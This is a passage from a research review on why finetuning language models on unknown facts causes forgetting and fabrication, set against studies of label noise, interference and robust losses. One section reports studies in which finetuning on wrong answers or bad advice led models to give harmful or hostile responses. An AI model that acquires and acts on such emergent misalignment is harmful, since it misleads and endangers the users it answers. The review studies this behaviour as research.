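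BERT was resistant to noise, but it also learned little from rare examples. When Tänzer and colleagues removed most examples of one type of entity, the model needed about 25 examples to begin predicting that type and about 100 to predict it with fair accuracy. A model that learns from frequent patterns will ignore a stray error, but for the same reason it will be slow to learn a fact that appears once.

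Later work showed that this plateau depends on the errors being random. For *NOISEBENCH*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) labeled the same 5,885 news sentences six times, using labels from experts, crowd workers, automatic methods and a language model. The share of wrong labels ranged from 5.5% to 45.6% across the six sets. For comparison, they simulated noise that mislabeled each entity type as each other type about as often as in the real data, but at random places in the text.

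With simulated noise, the model learned the correct labels first and memorized the errors much later, whereas with real noise it fitted the errors from the beginning. Annotators' errors often follow patterns, such as tagging "Swiss" as a location, and a model can learn these patterns along with the correct ones. Real noise also hurt performance more in five of the six cases. Training on expert labels with 5.5% errors gave an F1 score of 89.8 on clean test data, while training with 5.9% simulated noise gave 93.7, almost the same as training on clean labels.

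Early stopping did little against real noise. Even when Merdjanovska and colleagues chose the best epoch using the clean test set, which no developer could do in practice, the average score rose only from 77.2 to 77.8. Training on just the sentences with correct labels raised it to 86.0.

A false label can be easy to learn if it follows a pattern. This agrees with the results of Ren and colleagues, whose models did well with false answers they could predict. An unknown fact is a true label without a pattern, so it should behave more like simulated noise than like the errors of real annotators.

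### Memorizing errors without losing the rule

In some tasks a model can memorize wrong answers and still do well on new questions. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, with 5% of the sums wrong in every digit. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct sum for nearly all the additions with wrong targets, although it had never seen those correct sums. After step 5,000 it began giving the wrong targets instead. By the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

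The model also kept computing the correct sums internally, with the memorized errors added as small exceptions. After memorization, Du and colleagues could read the correct leading digit from an intermediate layer in about half of the corrupted examples. When they restored neuron activations from an earlier stage of training, the model lost much of what it had memorized, and its accuracy on new sums returned to 100%.

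A model that has learned the procedure for addition can apply it to a new sum, but the location of one village doesn't imply the location of another. Unknown facts might therefore do more harm than wrong sums. Contrasting these results with the forgetting in PaLM 2 doesn't establish this, because only 5% of the sums were wrong. For a training set with 5% unknown facts, the regression by Gekhman and colleagues predicts a loss of only $0.05 \times 8.3$, or about 0.4 points. Du and colleagues also expect generalization to collapse at much higher noise rates.

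Liu and Lu (2026) report the opposite order of learning under heavier noise in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. They trained two-layer networks, which are much simpler than language models, to add numbers modulo 113. At the very start of training, the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones. Their explanation is that when wrong labels are a small minority and every update uses the whole training set, an update can reduce the loss more on each wrongly labeled example than on each correct one. They expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, which developers normally use to finetune language models.

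They report the same early order on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but those figures don't show memorization. After one epoch with 5% wrong labels, the network's predictions matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. If the wrong labels were drawn evenly from the other nine digits, as in the arithmetic task, a network that had memorized nothing would match

$$\frac{1 - 0.0286}{9} = 10.8\%$$

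of them. The network had simply begun with very few correct predictions. In the second epoch, accuracy on correct labels was 46.29%, so the same formula gives 6.0% for the wrong ones, close to the reported 6.47%.

The arithmetic result may still be real. A plausible explanation is that until a network finds the rule for addition, correct sums are as arbitrary to it as wrong ones, so it has to memorize both. Networks usually learn correct labels first, but this requires a pattern they can already use. Liu and Lu also found that the networks eventually learned the rule. Even with 80% wrong labels, Liu and Lu recovered nearly perfect accuracy by keeping only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights.

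### Wrong answers in ordinary finetuning

Wrong labels reduce accuracy more in generative language models finetuned on common tasks than they did in BERT on its plateau. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B with 20%, 30% or 40% of the targets wrong. When classifying reviews as positive or negative, Qwen2 fell from 94.4% accuracy with clean labels to 57.7% with 40% of them flipped, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Spelling and grammar mistakes in the inputs made little difference.

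The question-answering part of the study is close to the experiment that prediction 4 calls for, because the false answers were true answers to other questions in the training set. Qwen2's F1 score fell from 68.0 to 49.7 as the share of false answers rose to 40%. Llama-2-7B scored 85.7 with clean answers, 79.0 with 20% false, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%, so a single run is evidently not very reliable. More importantly, each question came with a passage that contained the answer, so the model had to learn to ignore text that a model asked about Benedict from memory would not have.

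A wrong answer can also contain useful information. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) describes models trained on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Llama3-8B got better at new puzzles even when every answer in its training set was wrong, possibly because each answer assigns a role to every person, so a wrong answer can still have most of the roles right.

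Finetuning a model on wrong answers to questions it can answer may make it misaligned, meaning that it gives harmful or hostile responses to other questions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports on models finetuned on answers to mathematics problems, trivia and other questions. The researchers had a model rewrite its answers to be more and more wrong, then sorted the results by degree of wrongness. The more wrong the training answers were, the more misaligned the finetuned models became, but their loss of general ability did not follow the same order.

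Finetuning on bad advice has similar effects. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned responses to less than 5% of test prompts before finetuning and to more than 40% after finetuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports harm to GPT-4o when as little as 10% of the finetuning data was incorrect. In that study, when little of the data was correct, subtly wrong answers tended to harm alignment more than obviously wrong ones, which doesn't fully fit the idea that harm rises steadily as answers become more wrong.

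Random noise wouldn't teach a model to give bad answers, because it has no consistent pattern. A model can learn to give bad answers only if it recognizes the training answers as bad. It can recognize a wrong answer about the capital of France if it knows the capital is Paris, but it can't recognize a wrong county for an obscure village whose county it doesn't know. Studies of deliberately wrong answers therefore don't show how a model would respond to random answers on unknown questions.

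Even a single false fact can affect a model's output on other subjects if it conflicts with the model's existing knowledge. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports that inserting such facts into PaLM-8B during finetuning changed the model's hallucinations on logically unrelated prompts. After as few as ten presentations of a fact, the model retained some of its main keywords through further training. The effect on unrelated prompts resembles the spread of damage across relations that Gekhman and colleagues observed, but the new facts in their data were true.

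### How the learning curves compare

The table sets the order of learning for unknown facts beside that for wrong labels.

| Training labels | When the model fits them | Accuracy on other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts (Gekhman and colleagues) | Mostly after the known facts | Falls as the model fits them |
| Randomly permuted name tags (Tänzer and colleagues) | After a plateau of several epochs | Level on the plateau, then falls |
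| Annotators' errors (Merdjanovska and colleagues) | From the beginning | Ideal early stopping helps little |
| Wrong sums, 5% (Du and colleagues) | After the model has learned to add | Stays nearly perfect |
| Wrong sums modulo 113 (Liu and Lu) | Slightly before correct sums | Rises much later in training |

The curve for unknown facts is most like the one for random name tags. In both cases the model first fits the examples that agree with what it can already predict, and accuracy elsewhere declines once it fits the rest. BERT fit the wrong tags late because it had to make exceptions to patterns it had learned. PaLM 2 had little evidence against the unknown answers, but it fit them late because it had to store each one separately, while known facts needed hardly any new storage.

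The two cases also differ in what a model does before it memorizes. BERT first predicted the correct tag for a mislabeled name, and the model trained on sums first gave the correct sum, so developers who stop training at that point get what they wanted. When the fact is unknown, the model guesses blindly at that stage. Stopping there would avoid memorization, but the model would still name a birthplace for everyone it was asked about.

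Memorization can then make the guesses more confident, as it did in the small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained on invented biographies. Those models were still less confident about people outside the training set than about people in it, so some signal of unfamiliarity remained. Early stopping might therefore make fabrications less confident, even if it doesn't reduce their number.

### The comparison nobody has run

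Prediction 4 is that random wrong answers do the same damage as unknown true ones. No published experiment appears to compare the two directly under the same conditions. Ren and colleagues come closest, but their false answers were the ones the model already believed. In their terms, they tested answers that were true and predictable, true and unpredictable, and false and predictable, but not answers that were false and unpredictable.

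The experiment would be simple to run with the data from Gekhman and colleagues. One copy of a model would train on the unknown facts as they are, and another would train on the same questions with the answers shuffled within each relation, so that the question about Benedict, for example, is paired with another village's county. The pool of answers and the blind guess would stay the same. Researchers could then compare how many known facts each model forgets. To measure fabrication as well, they would need to include some examples of abstention.

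Experiments with invented people offer a partial substitute. If someone assigns birth years to imaginary people at random, shuffling the years among those new to the model produces the same kind of training set, because imaginary people have no real birth years for the original answers to match. The unknown people in Dang and colleagues' experiments come close to this condition, so the accuracy the models lost shows how much damage essentially random answers can do. Dang and colleagues found the same pattern with real unknown facts, consistent with prediction 4, but they didn't compare the size of the damage under matched conditions.

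With real facts, true answers might do somewhat less harm than shuffled ones. Names can contain clues to birthplaces, which shuffling would destroy. Some facts that count as unknown may also be stored in the model but hard to recall. Under the last section's generous assumption about such facts, the coefficient for facts that are really missing is −11.4. Shuffling would also turn the stored facts into errors, so training entirely on shuffled answers should lower performance by at least 11.4 points, compared with 8.3 for the true answers. A gap of about three points would therefore be compatible with treating the missing facts as noise.

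## Evidence on mechanism: learned guessing or damaged memory

If unknown targets do harm because a model can't predict them, two sets of equally unpredictable answers should do equal harm. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by inventing places and assigning countries to them at random. After learning a million such facts, a model lost 39 points of accuracy on real places when the invented names resembled real ones, and at most about 4 points when they were random identifiers. This is hard to reconcile with label noise as an explanation of factual forgetting. The experiment did not measure fabrication, which may have a different cause.

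### Three explanations of forgetting

The explanation closest to label noise is that the model learns to guess. SFT trains it to answer every training question, including those it knows nothing about, so it may come to rely less on its stored knowledge even when that knowledge includes the answer. Schulman and Goldberg made this argument about fabrication, and here it is extended to forgetting. If it is right, the same number of unknown facts should do similar damage whatever they are about.

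Another possibility is limited capacity. A network can store only so much, and near that limit new facts would have to displace old ones. If this is the cause, forgetting should affect everything the model knows and increase with the number of new facts.

Interference can happen even when a model's memory isn't full. A network represents each entity as a long list of numbers, and similar entities have similar lists. A change that stores a fact about one place therefore also alters the model's output for similar places. If interference explains the losses, they should occur mainly for entities similar to the new ones, and learning facts about something unlike anything the model knows should do little harm.

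### Forgetting follows the storage of new facts

Kaplan and colleagues first repeated a simpler version of Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. They sorted facts with SliCK and trained only on the two extremes, 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones. The test questions covered other HighlyKnown facts from the same four relations, such as which country a place is in. Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters reached 93% on these questions within two epochs, then lost about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion lost 11 to 12 points. Accuracy dropped more on facts the models knew less securely. On MaybeKnown questions, the smallest model fell from about 64% to 43%.

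The researchers then trained only some of the layers. Models like these alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, for example from a name in the question to the point where the answer begins. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and earlier research suggests that they hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The table shows the smallest model's accuracy in percent.

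| Layers trained | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, without unknown facts | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers let the model learn the task but almost none of the new facts, and it forgot very little. Intermediate cases fit the same pattern. Training one part of the feed-forward layers let the model learn 24% of the unknown facts and left held-out accuracy at 88%. In the two larger models, however, training all the attention parameters still caused forgetting, and the researchers had to train only a single attention matrix to prevent it.

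The PaLM 2 experiments left open whether the harm comes from storing unknown answers or just from the large gradients they produce, and these results help with that question. In the attention-only run, 99% of the unknown targets remained unlearned and so kept producing large gradients, yet the model retained the known facts. The run also counts against the simplest version of the guessing explanation, since the model was trained on 8,000 confident answers to questions it couldn't answer and still recalled the known facts. It may have become more likely to guess on unfamiliar questions, but the test did not include any.

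### Holding a model to its earlier answers

Freezing layers is no use to a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts. For that case, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy as the "teacher". Then they trained on known and unknown facts together with the loss

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(\tau)}_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p^{(\tau)}_{\text{model}}\big).$$

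The first term is the log loss on the target. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the teacher's probabilities on the same training text, averaged over tokens. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. The temperature $\tau$ was 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the most probable tokens count for more. This resembles early-learning regularization, which also uses a model's earlier outputs to stabilize its later ones.

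Held-out accuracy ended at about 91%, only 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts. The model can learn that Benedict is in Hubbard County even though the distillation loss pulls it toward its old guesses. If the teacher were certain of a wrong county, the combined loss with these settings would be lowest when the model gave the right county a probability of about 63% and the wrong one about 37%. The model would still favor the right county, but with less confidence than under log loss alone.

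Penalties on changes to the parameters themselves worked much less well. Several standard methods, including LoRA, left held-out accuracy between 80% and 84%, compared with 78% for ordinary SFT. In a further test with invented place names, applying the distillation penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens reduced forgetting from about 10 points to 3, while a penalty on 76 random tokens had no effect. Preventing forgetting therefore seems to depend on preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers.

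Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. The table gives accuracy on 229 held-out questions whose answers the base model knew well, and how often a judging model preferred the finetuned model's responses to reference responses.

| Training | Factual accuracy after five epochs (%) | Preferred responses after four epochs (%) |
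|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5 | 50.5 |
| Self-distillation | 85.2 | 52.3 |
| Attention layers only | 86.0 | 47.2 |

The base model scored about 82% and 39%. The preference rate varied by a point or two between evaluations of the same model, so there is no clear evidence that self-distillation improved the responses, but it didn't make them noticeably worse. Under ordinary SFT, factual accuracy peaked at 86.9% after three epochs and dropped to 80.3% after the fourth, which the researchers selected because its responses were preferred. A developer who stops training when the responses look best may therefore stop after the forgetting has begun.

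### The invented places

Self-distillation would suppress either a guessing habit or interference, because both change the model's outputs. To tell them apart, Kaplan and colleagues needed new facts that differed only in how much they resembled old ones. They used a single question, "Which country is X located in?", and two kinds of invented place. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers assigned each place a real country at random, with the countries about equally common.

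The model learned every invented fact in all conditions and kept at least 90% accuracy on the known facts in its training set. Forgetting of held-out places grew with the number of name-like places, from several points for a thousand to 39 for a million. With random identifiers instead, forgetting stayed between 0 and 4 points throughout. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or random labels made little difference. Forgetting was then 38 to 41 points for a million name-like places and about 4 points for a million identifiers.

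A graded version with 10,000 facts used mixed names, made by replacing one or two pieces of a name with pieces of identifiers. Similarity in the table is the average cosine similarity to real cities in the base model's last layer. A value of 1 would mean that two representations point in the same direction.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
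| Mixed name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Mixed name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Mixed name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The researchers measured similarity before finetuning, so the order of the damage could be predicted. They also tracked the representations of held-out places during training. These shifted by about 5% in the first epoch whatever the new names looked like, presumably because the model was learning the question format. The shift then grew to about 11% with mixed names, but stayed near 5% with identifiers and with mixed names under self-distillation.

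Capacity can't explain the difference, since both kinds of place require the model to store the same number of countries. But the experiment probably used only a small fraction of the model's capacity. Storing one country out of 200 takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million of these facts take less than 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion parameters. Capacity could still matter for a much smaller model or a much larger number of facts.

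### How learning about Bergadena can change the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$ has a representation $k_x$, called its key, and each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. The memory is a matrix that adds up all the stored pairs, and the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ comes from multiplying the matrix by the key:

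$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. Looking up Milan retrieves a blend of every stored answer, each weighted by how much its subject's key overlaps with Milan's. Italy is the top answer as long as Milan's own entry outweighs the rest.

One step of SFT on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece adds

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u)\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^\top,$$

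where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average output direction, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The score of country $y$ for Milan therefore changes by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u\rangle \;\times\; \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle.$$

Suppose the output directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and the model initially guesses Italy for Bergadena with probability 0.5 and Greece with probability 0.1. The first factor is then $0.9\eta$ for Greece and $-0.5\eta$ for Italy. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan have an overlap of 0.7, Italy's lead over Greece in the answer for Milan shrinks by $1.4\eta \times 0.7 = 0.98\eta$. If the new place is instead given as an identifier whose key has no overlap with Milan's, the lead doesn't change.

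With many new facts, the pushes towards different countries partly cancel, but a random remainder builds up. The researchers approximate the chance of losing a fact as

$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right), \qquad S = \sum_j \rho_j^2.$$

Here $g$ is a decreasing function, $m$ is the correct answer's original lead, $d$ is the dimension of the keys, and $\rho_j$ is the overlap between the old subject and new subject $j$. If all $M$ new subjects have the same overlap $\rho$, then $\sqrt S = \rho\sqrt M$, and doubling the overlap does as much damage as quadrupling the number of new subjects. The formula also implies that the model loses facts with a small lead first, which fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown questions.

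However, the similarities in the last table can't simply be the overlaps in this formula. An average similarity of 0.45 would give a million identifiers an $S$ of at least $0.45^2 \times 10^6$, or about 200,000, while $S$ for 10,000 mixed names can't exceed 10,000. The identifiers should then have done more damage than the mixed names, but they did at most about 4 points of damage and the mixed names did 10.3. A likely reason is that much of the measured similarity is common to almost any text. That part would push all real places the same way, and the known facts in the training set could correct it. Kaplan and colleagues present the model as qualitative. For example, it assumes that keys stay fixed during training, although the researchers observed them moving.

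A more general analysis reaches a similar formula without treating the network as a single matrix. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, approximate how learning one token changes another prediction, using the model's errors on the two tokens and the similarity of its internal representations. They distinguish "collision", where a few strongly conflicting updates do the damage, from "erosion", where many weak conflicts add up. Their warning sign for collision is the energy of an update,

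$$E = 1 - 2p(y) + \sum_a p(a)^2,$$

when it is well above 1. For a model that spreads its guess evenly over 100 counties, $E$ is 0.99. For one that gives a wrong answer 90% and the target almost nothing, it is about 1.8. By this measure, a target that contradicts a firm belief is more dangerous than one about which the model is merely ignorant.

### What is left of the noise explanation

The theory of label noise predicted that the damage from unknown facts wouldn't depend on which entities they concern. The results for invented places contradict this prediction for forgetting. No model could have predicted the country of Bergadena or of Loc_fcfb46ee, and the model memorized facts about both kinds of place equally well. But fitting a million random labels did almost no harm when the places had unfamiliar-looking names like Loc_fcfb46ee. This agrees with Arpit and colleagues' suspicion that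 large networks can fit noise without disturbing what they have learned.

Unpredictability still matters in the memory model. The factor $u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u$ is the same gap between target and prediction that drives learning from noisy labels, and it would be close to zero for a fact the model already knew. The larger the gap, the more learning a new fact disturbs old facts whose keys overlap with its own.

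The two kinds of place may not have been equally unpredictable to the model at the start. "Bergadena" might suggest Italy, so a target of Greece would contradict the model's guess, while an identifier suggests no particular country. These stronger initial errors could cause some of the extra damage. Comparing the losses on the two sets before training would show how large the difference was.

A model could also learn to guess only for subjects that look like identifiers, since Kang and colleagues found that models respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar questions. The graded series fits this too, because such a habit should carry over to real cities more readily when the training names resemble them. The experiment therefore rules out a guessing habit that spreads to all questions equally, but not one that spreads by resemblance. The wrong answers might help distinguish this narrower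 habit from interference. If interference is the cause, the wrong country given for Milan should be one the model learned for similar invented names, whereas wrong answers from a guessing habit should follow the overall mix of countries in the training set.

### Damage that depends on the question

Interference between similar names doesn't easily explain why Gekhman and colleagues found harm on relations that were absent from training. Dang and colleagues suggest that damage may also spread through the wording of questions. They used both direct questions and short reasoning tasks about invented people, such as naming the tenth anniversary of someone's death. They finetuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on unknown people in one task at a time, then tested it on people it knew, using the original task and rewritten versions of that task. Accuracy on the original task fell by 25.6 points on average.

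| Version of the task | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | 18.8 points lost | 16.6 points lost |
| Different wording | 6.7 points lost | 5.9 points lost |

The damage depended far more on a question's wording than on its meaning. Questions about whether a birth year is even use nearly the same words as the training questions about whether it is odd, but mean something different, and performance on them fell nearly as much as on paraphrases. The question templates in EntityQuestions share many words, so some damage could spread between unrelated relations.

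The same experiments show that resemblance between names isn't enough to cause forgetting. The invented people all had similar names, yet unknown facts of one type barely reduced accuracy on the other types. Unknown death years cut accuracy on death years from 65.0% to 32.2%, while unknown birth years cut it only to 61.8%. If the key in the memory model represented only the person, accuracy on birth and death years should have fallen more equally, since both answers are years. Either the key must also include what the question asks, or the known death years in the training set protected the other death-year facts. A habit of guessing on one type of question would produce the same pattern.

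In some cases the stored fact was plainly intact. Training on the anniversary task with unknown people cut the model's accuracy on that task from 67.7% to 9.1%, although the task begins by stating the year of death. When asked directly when the known people died, the model was right 66.9% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the baseline. Similarly, accuracy on a task about the letters in a university's name fell from 65.3% to 15.6%, while accuracy on direct questions about universities stayed about the same. But training on a task that compares two people's fields of study also cut accuracy on direct questions about fields, from 29.7% to 15.7%.

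### Neglect of the subject

A model can fail to use a fact it has stored intact if it pays too little attention to the name in the question. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) worked out how training could cause this in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. In their simulations, the model had seen every fact in pretraining, some often and some rarely. Finetuning on the often-seen facts still gave about 10% better accuracy than finetuning on the rarely seen ones.

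The analysis uses a transformer with one attention layer. Each question contains a subject ("Edwin Wallock") and a relation ("occupation"), and the relation alone supports a plausible guess, such as "actor". For each training fact, the gradient shifts attention towards whichever of the two better reduces the error, which is the subject if the model has stored the fact strongly and the relation if it has stored it weakly. The shift affects every question about occupations, because they all share the relation. After a shift towards the relation, stored facts remain in the parameters, but the weakly stored ones no longer determine the answer. In the proof, if one fact is stored twice as strongly as another, the model can still recall it until attention to the subject falls to half the level at which the weaker fact is lost.

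Ghosal and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B on two training sets with identical answers, one about popular subjects and the other about obscure ones. In both sets, the answer was "USA" for every question about a country, "soccer" for every sport and "actor" for every occupation. The test questions all had different answers, so a model that had only learned to say "actor" would fail. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones, and the second model's attention to the subject was weaker. The gap was small for the most popular fifth of the test subjects and widened as the researchers included less popular ones, as the theory predicts for weakly stored facts.

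In this theory, the model learns to guess blindly by ignoring the subject and answering from the relation, even on questions it could have answered. The theory also explains why mixing in known facts helps, since these shift attention back to the subject. A random half of the training data did nearly as well as the most popular half.

Dang and colleagues found the same association in Qwen2.5-1.5B. As the share of unknown facts rose, attention to people's names fell along with accuracy. When they added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their values before training, forgetting decreased substantially. But those outputs depend on everything the earlier layers compute, so the penalty limits changes throughout the network and doesn't isolate attention as the cause.

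Other evidence points to the feed-forward layers. In the smallest model that Kaplan and colleagues tested, training only those layers reproduced all the forgetting, while training only attention caused hardly any. This doesn't refute Ghosal's theory, because half of the training facts were HighlyKnown and should have kept attention on the subject, and the test facts were the kind least affected when attention moves away from the subject. Attention can also shift even when its parameters are frozen, because changes in the feed-forward layers alter its inputs.

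### Erased, or only out of reach

Dang and colleagues' results with a remedy they call KnownPatch suggest that much of the lost knowledge is recoverable. They trained a model on unknown facts of every type and finished with a small batch of known ones. When the final batch made up 20% of the data, accuracy on other known facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same examples in shuffled order gave lower accuracy. Accuracy recovered substantially even for types of fact missing from the final batch. The model must still have had the test answers, because the final batch contained none of them.

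The results of Zucchet and colleagues look more like damaged memory. They took a small model that had learned invented biographies of 64,000 people and finetuned it on new people. Accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. The model's attention patterns barely changed. A tiny network with no attention layers behaved the same way when it learned 8,192 random pairs and was then trained on new ones, which led the researchers to attribute the collapse to the feed-forward memories. Mixing the old biographies into the finetuning data helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

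The small model's collapse came earlier than the forgetting in PaLM 2 and Qwen, which happened as those models learned new facts. A plausible reason is that the small model began with confident wrong predictions about the new people, so the errors driving the first updates were large. Novelty also mattered, since finetuning a model on people it had seen only rarely raised its accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70% without a sudden loss elsewhere.

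Pretraining-style text can do similar damage, contrary to the objection by Goldberg's reader that finetuning is only more pretraining. Dang and colleagues trained a model on their questions and answers joined into continuous text. With the original batch size, training on unknown birth years reduced accuracy on known ones from 65.5% to 56.0%. When they updated the model after every example instead of every 16, accuracy was 1.9%, compared with 41.9% for a model trained the same way on known facts. The number of updates seems to matter as well as the content.

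A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show what happened to the fact. *Knowing but Not Saying* adds a third possibility, that the model gives the right answer in words the grading doesn't accept. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites earlier studies in which forgetting after finetuning often reflected a change in how the model responds. Kaplan and colleagues accept that interference may disrupt access to a fact without erasing it. A user who asks about Milan and gets the answer "Greece" can't tell whether the fact is erased or just inaccessible, but the difference matters to a developer, who may be able to restore access with a few known examples.

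### Fabrication can arise before finetuning

These tests of forgetting don't show why a model answers questions about subjects that weren't in its training data. The models that Zucchet and colleagues trained on biographies already fabricated details during pretraining, with no question-and-answer format to imitate. Unknown targets in SFT therefore can't be the only source of fabrication, though Kang and colleagues' experiments show that such targets influence a model's output when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

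In the memory model, this could happen without any habit of guessing. A new name has a key too, and multiplying the memory by that key returns a blend of the answers stored for similar names. If one of those names is close enough, its answer may dominate the blend, and the model will give that answer with some confidence. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that storing more people in a network of fixed size would bring their keys closer together and make unseen people harder to recognize as unseen. Teaching a model a million places like Bergadena might then make it fabricate more about other unfamiliar places, as well as forget real ones. To test this, researchers would need to ask the finetuned model about invented places that were not in its training data and allow "I don't know" as an answer.

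## Trials of noise-robust losses

A robust loss is the simplest remedy in the theory of label noise. The developer only has to change the formula for the training error, without testing which facts the model knows. In trials on language models, robust losses greatly raised accuracy when the base model was already good at a task, but prevented learning when it wasn't. Their effect on fabrication is mostly unknown because the trials measured accuracy, calibration or faithfulness to a supplied text.

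### How little an unknown fact counts

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, finetuned language models with a family of losses

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the target token. This is Zhang and Sabuncu's generalized cross-entropy, with $\alpha$ in place of $q$. Zhang and Sabuncu kept the exponent at or below 1, while Li and colleagues tried values up to 10. The loss approaches the log loss as $\alpha$ goes to 0, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the linear loss $1-p$.

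The slope of $f_\alpha$ with respect to $p$ is $-p^{\alpha-1}$, and $p$ rises with the target's score at the rate $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the two gives the force with which training pushes the score up:

$$W_\alpha(p) = p^\alpha(1-p).$$

If a model assigns probability 0.01 to an unknown target and 0.8 to a fairly well-known one, log loss gives them weights of 0.99 and 0.20, so the unknown target has about five times as much influence. The linear loss gives them weights of 0.0099 and 0.16, so the known target has 16 times as much influence and the unknown one has almost none.

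The unknown fact also takes much longer to learn under the linear loss. If training moved only the target's score, at a speed equal to this weight, raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.5 would take about 19 times as long as under log loss, and raising it from 0.001 would take about 128 times as long. The weight is largest at $p = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 0 for log loss and 0.5 for the linear loss. The linear loss therefore gives the most weight to facts that the model partly knows, which Gekhman and colleagues found make the best training data.

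None of this makes the model less likely to guess. In the birthplace example, 30% of the unknown people were born in the United States. A model that can't tell these people apart minimizes its average linear loss by giving "the United States" a probability of 1, even though that answer is wrong 70% of the time. The average loss is then 0.70, compared with 0.84 for a distribution that matches the real shares.

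### Strong and weak base models

Li and colleagues compared the losses on worked solutions to mathematics problems, on medical reasoning, and on puzzles that use figfonts, which draw large letters out of ordinary characters. Pretraining covers mathematics well, medicine partly and these puzzles hardly at all. The researchers measured this coverage by the average probability that the base model gave to the target tokens. The scores in the table are percentages, averaged over five tests for mathematics and ten for medicine. For puzzles, the score is the share of exact matches.

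| Data | Base model | Average target probability | Log loss | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

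Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 20.2 on the mathematics tests before finetuning, so finetuning with log loss added little. Finetuning with a version of log loss that skips every token with a probability below 0.2 raised the average to 38.2, which suggests that the improbable tokens were the problem. But many improbable tokens in a worked solution are probably choices of wording or method that have equally good alternatives, unlike a name such as "Hubbard County", and the tests grade only the final answer.

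Although the two losses tied on medical reasoning overall, each did much better than the other on some question sets. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.3% with log loss and 42.2% with the linear loss on one set of clinical questions, but 32.1% and 44.9% on another. No model finetuned with the linear loss solved any of the puzzles. Log loss also did better when the researchers finetuned models on seven languages that are rare in pretraining data, such as Wolof and Zulu. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 16.1% on these languages with log loss and 11.5% with the linear loss.

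### Choosing a loss for data full of facts

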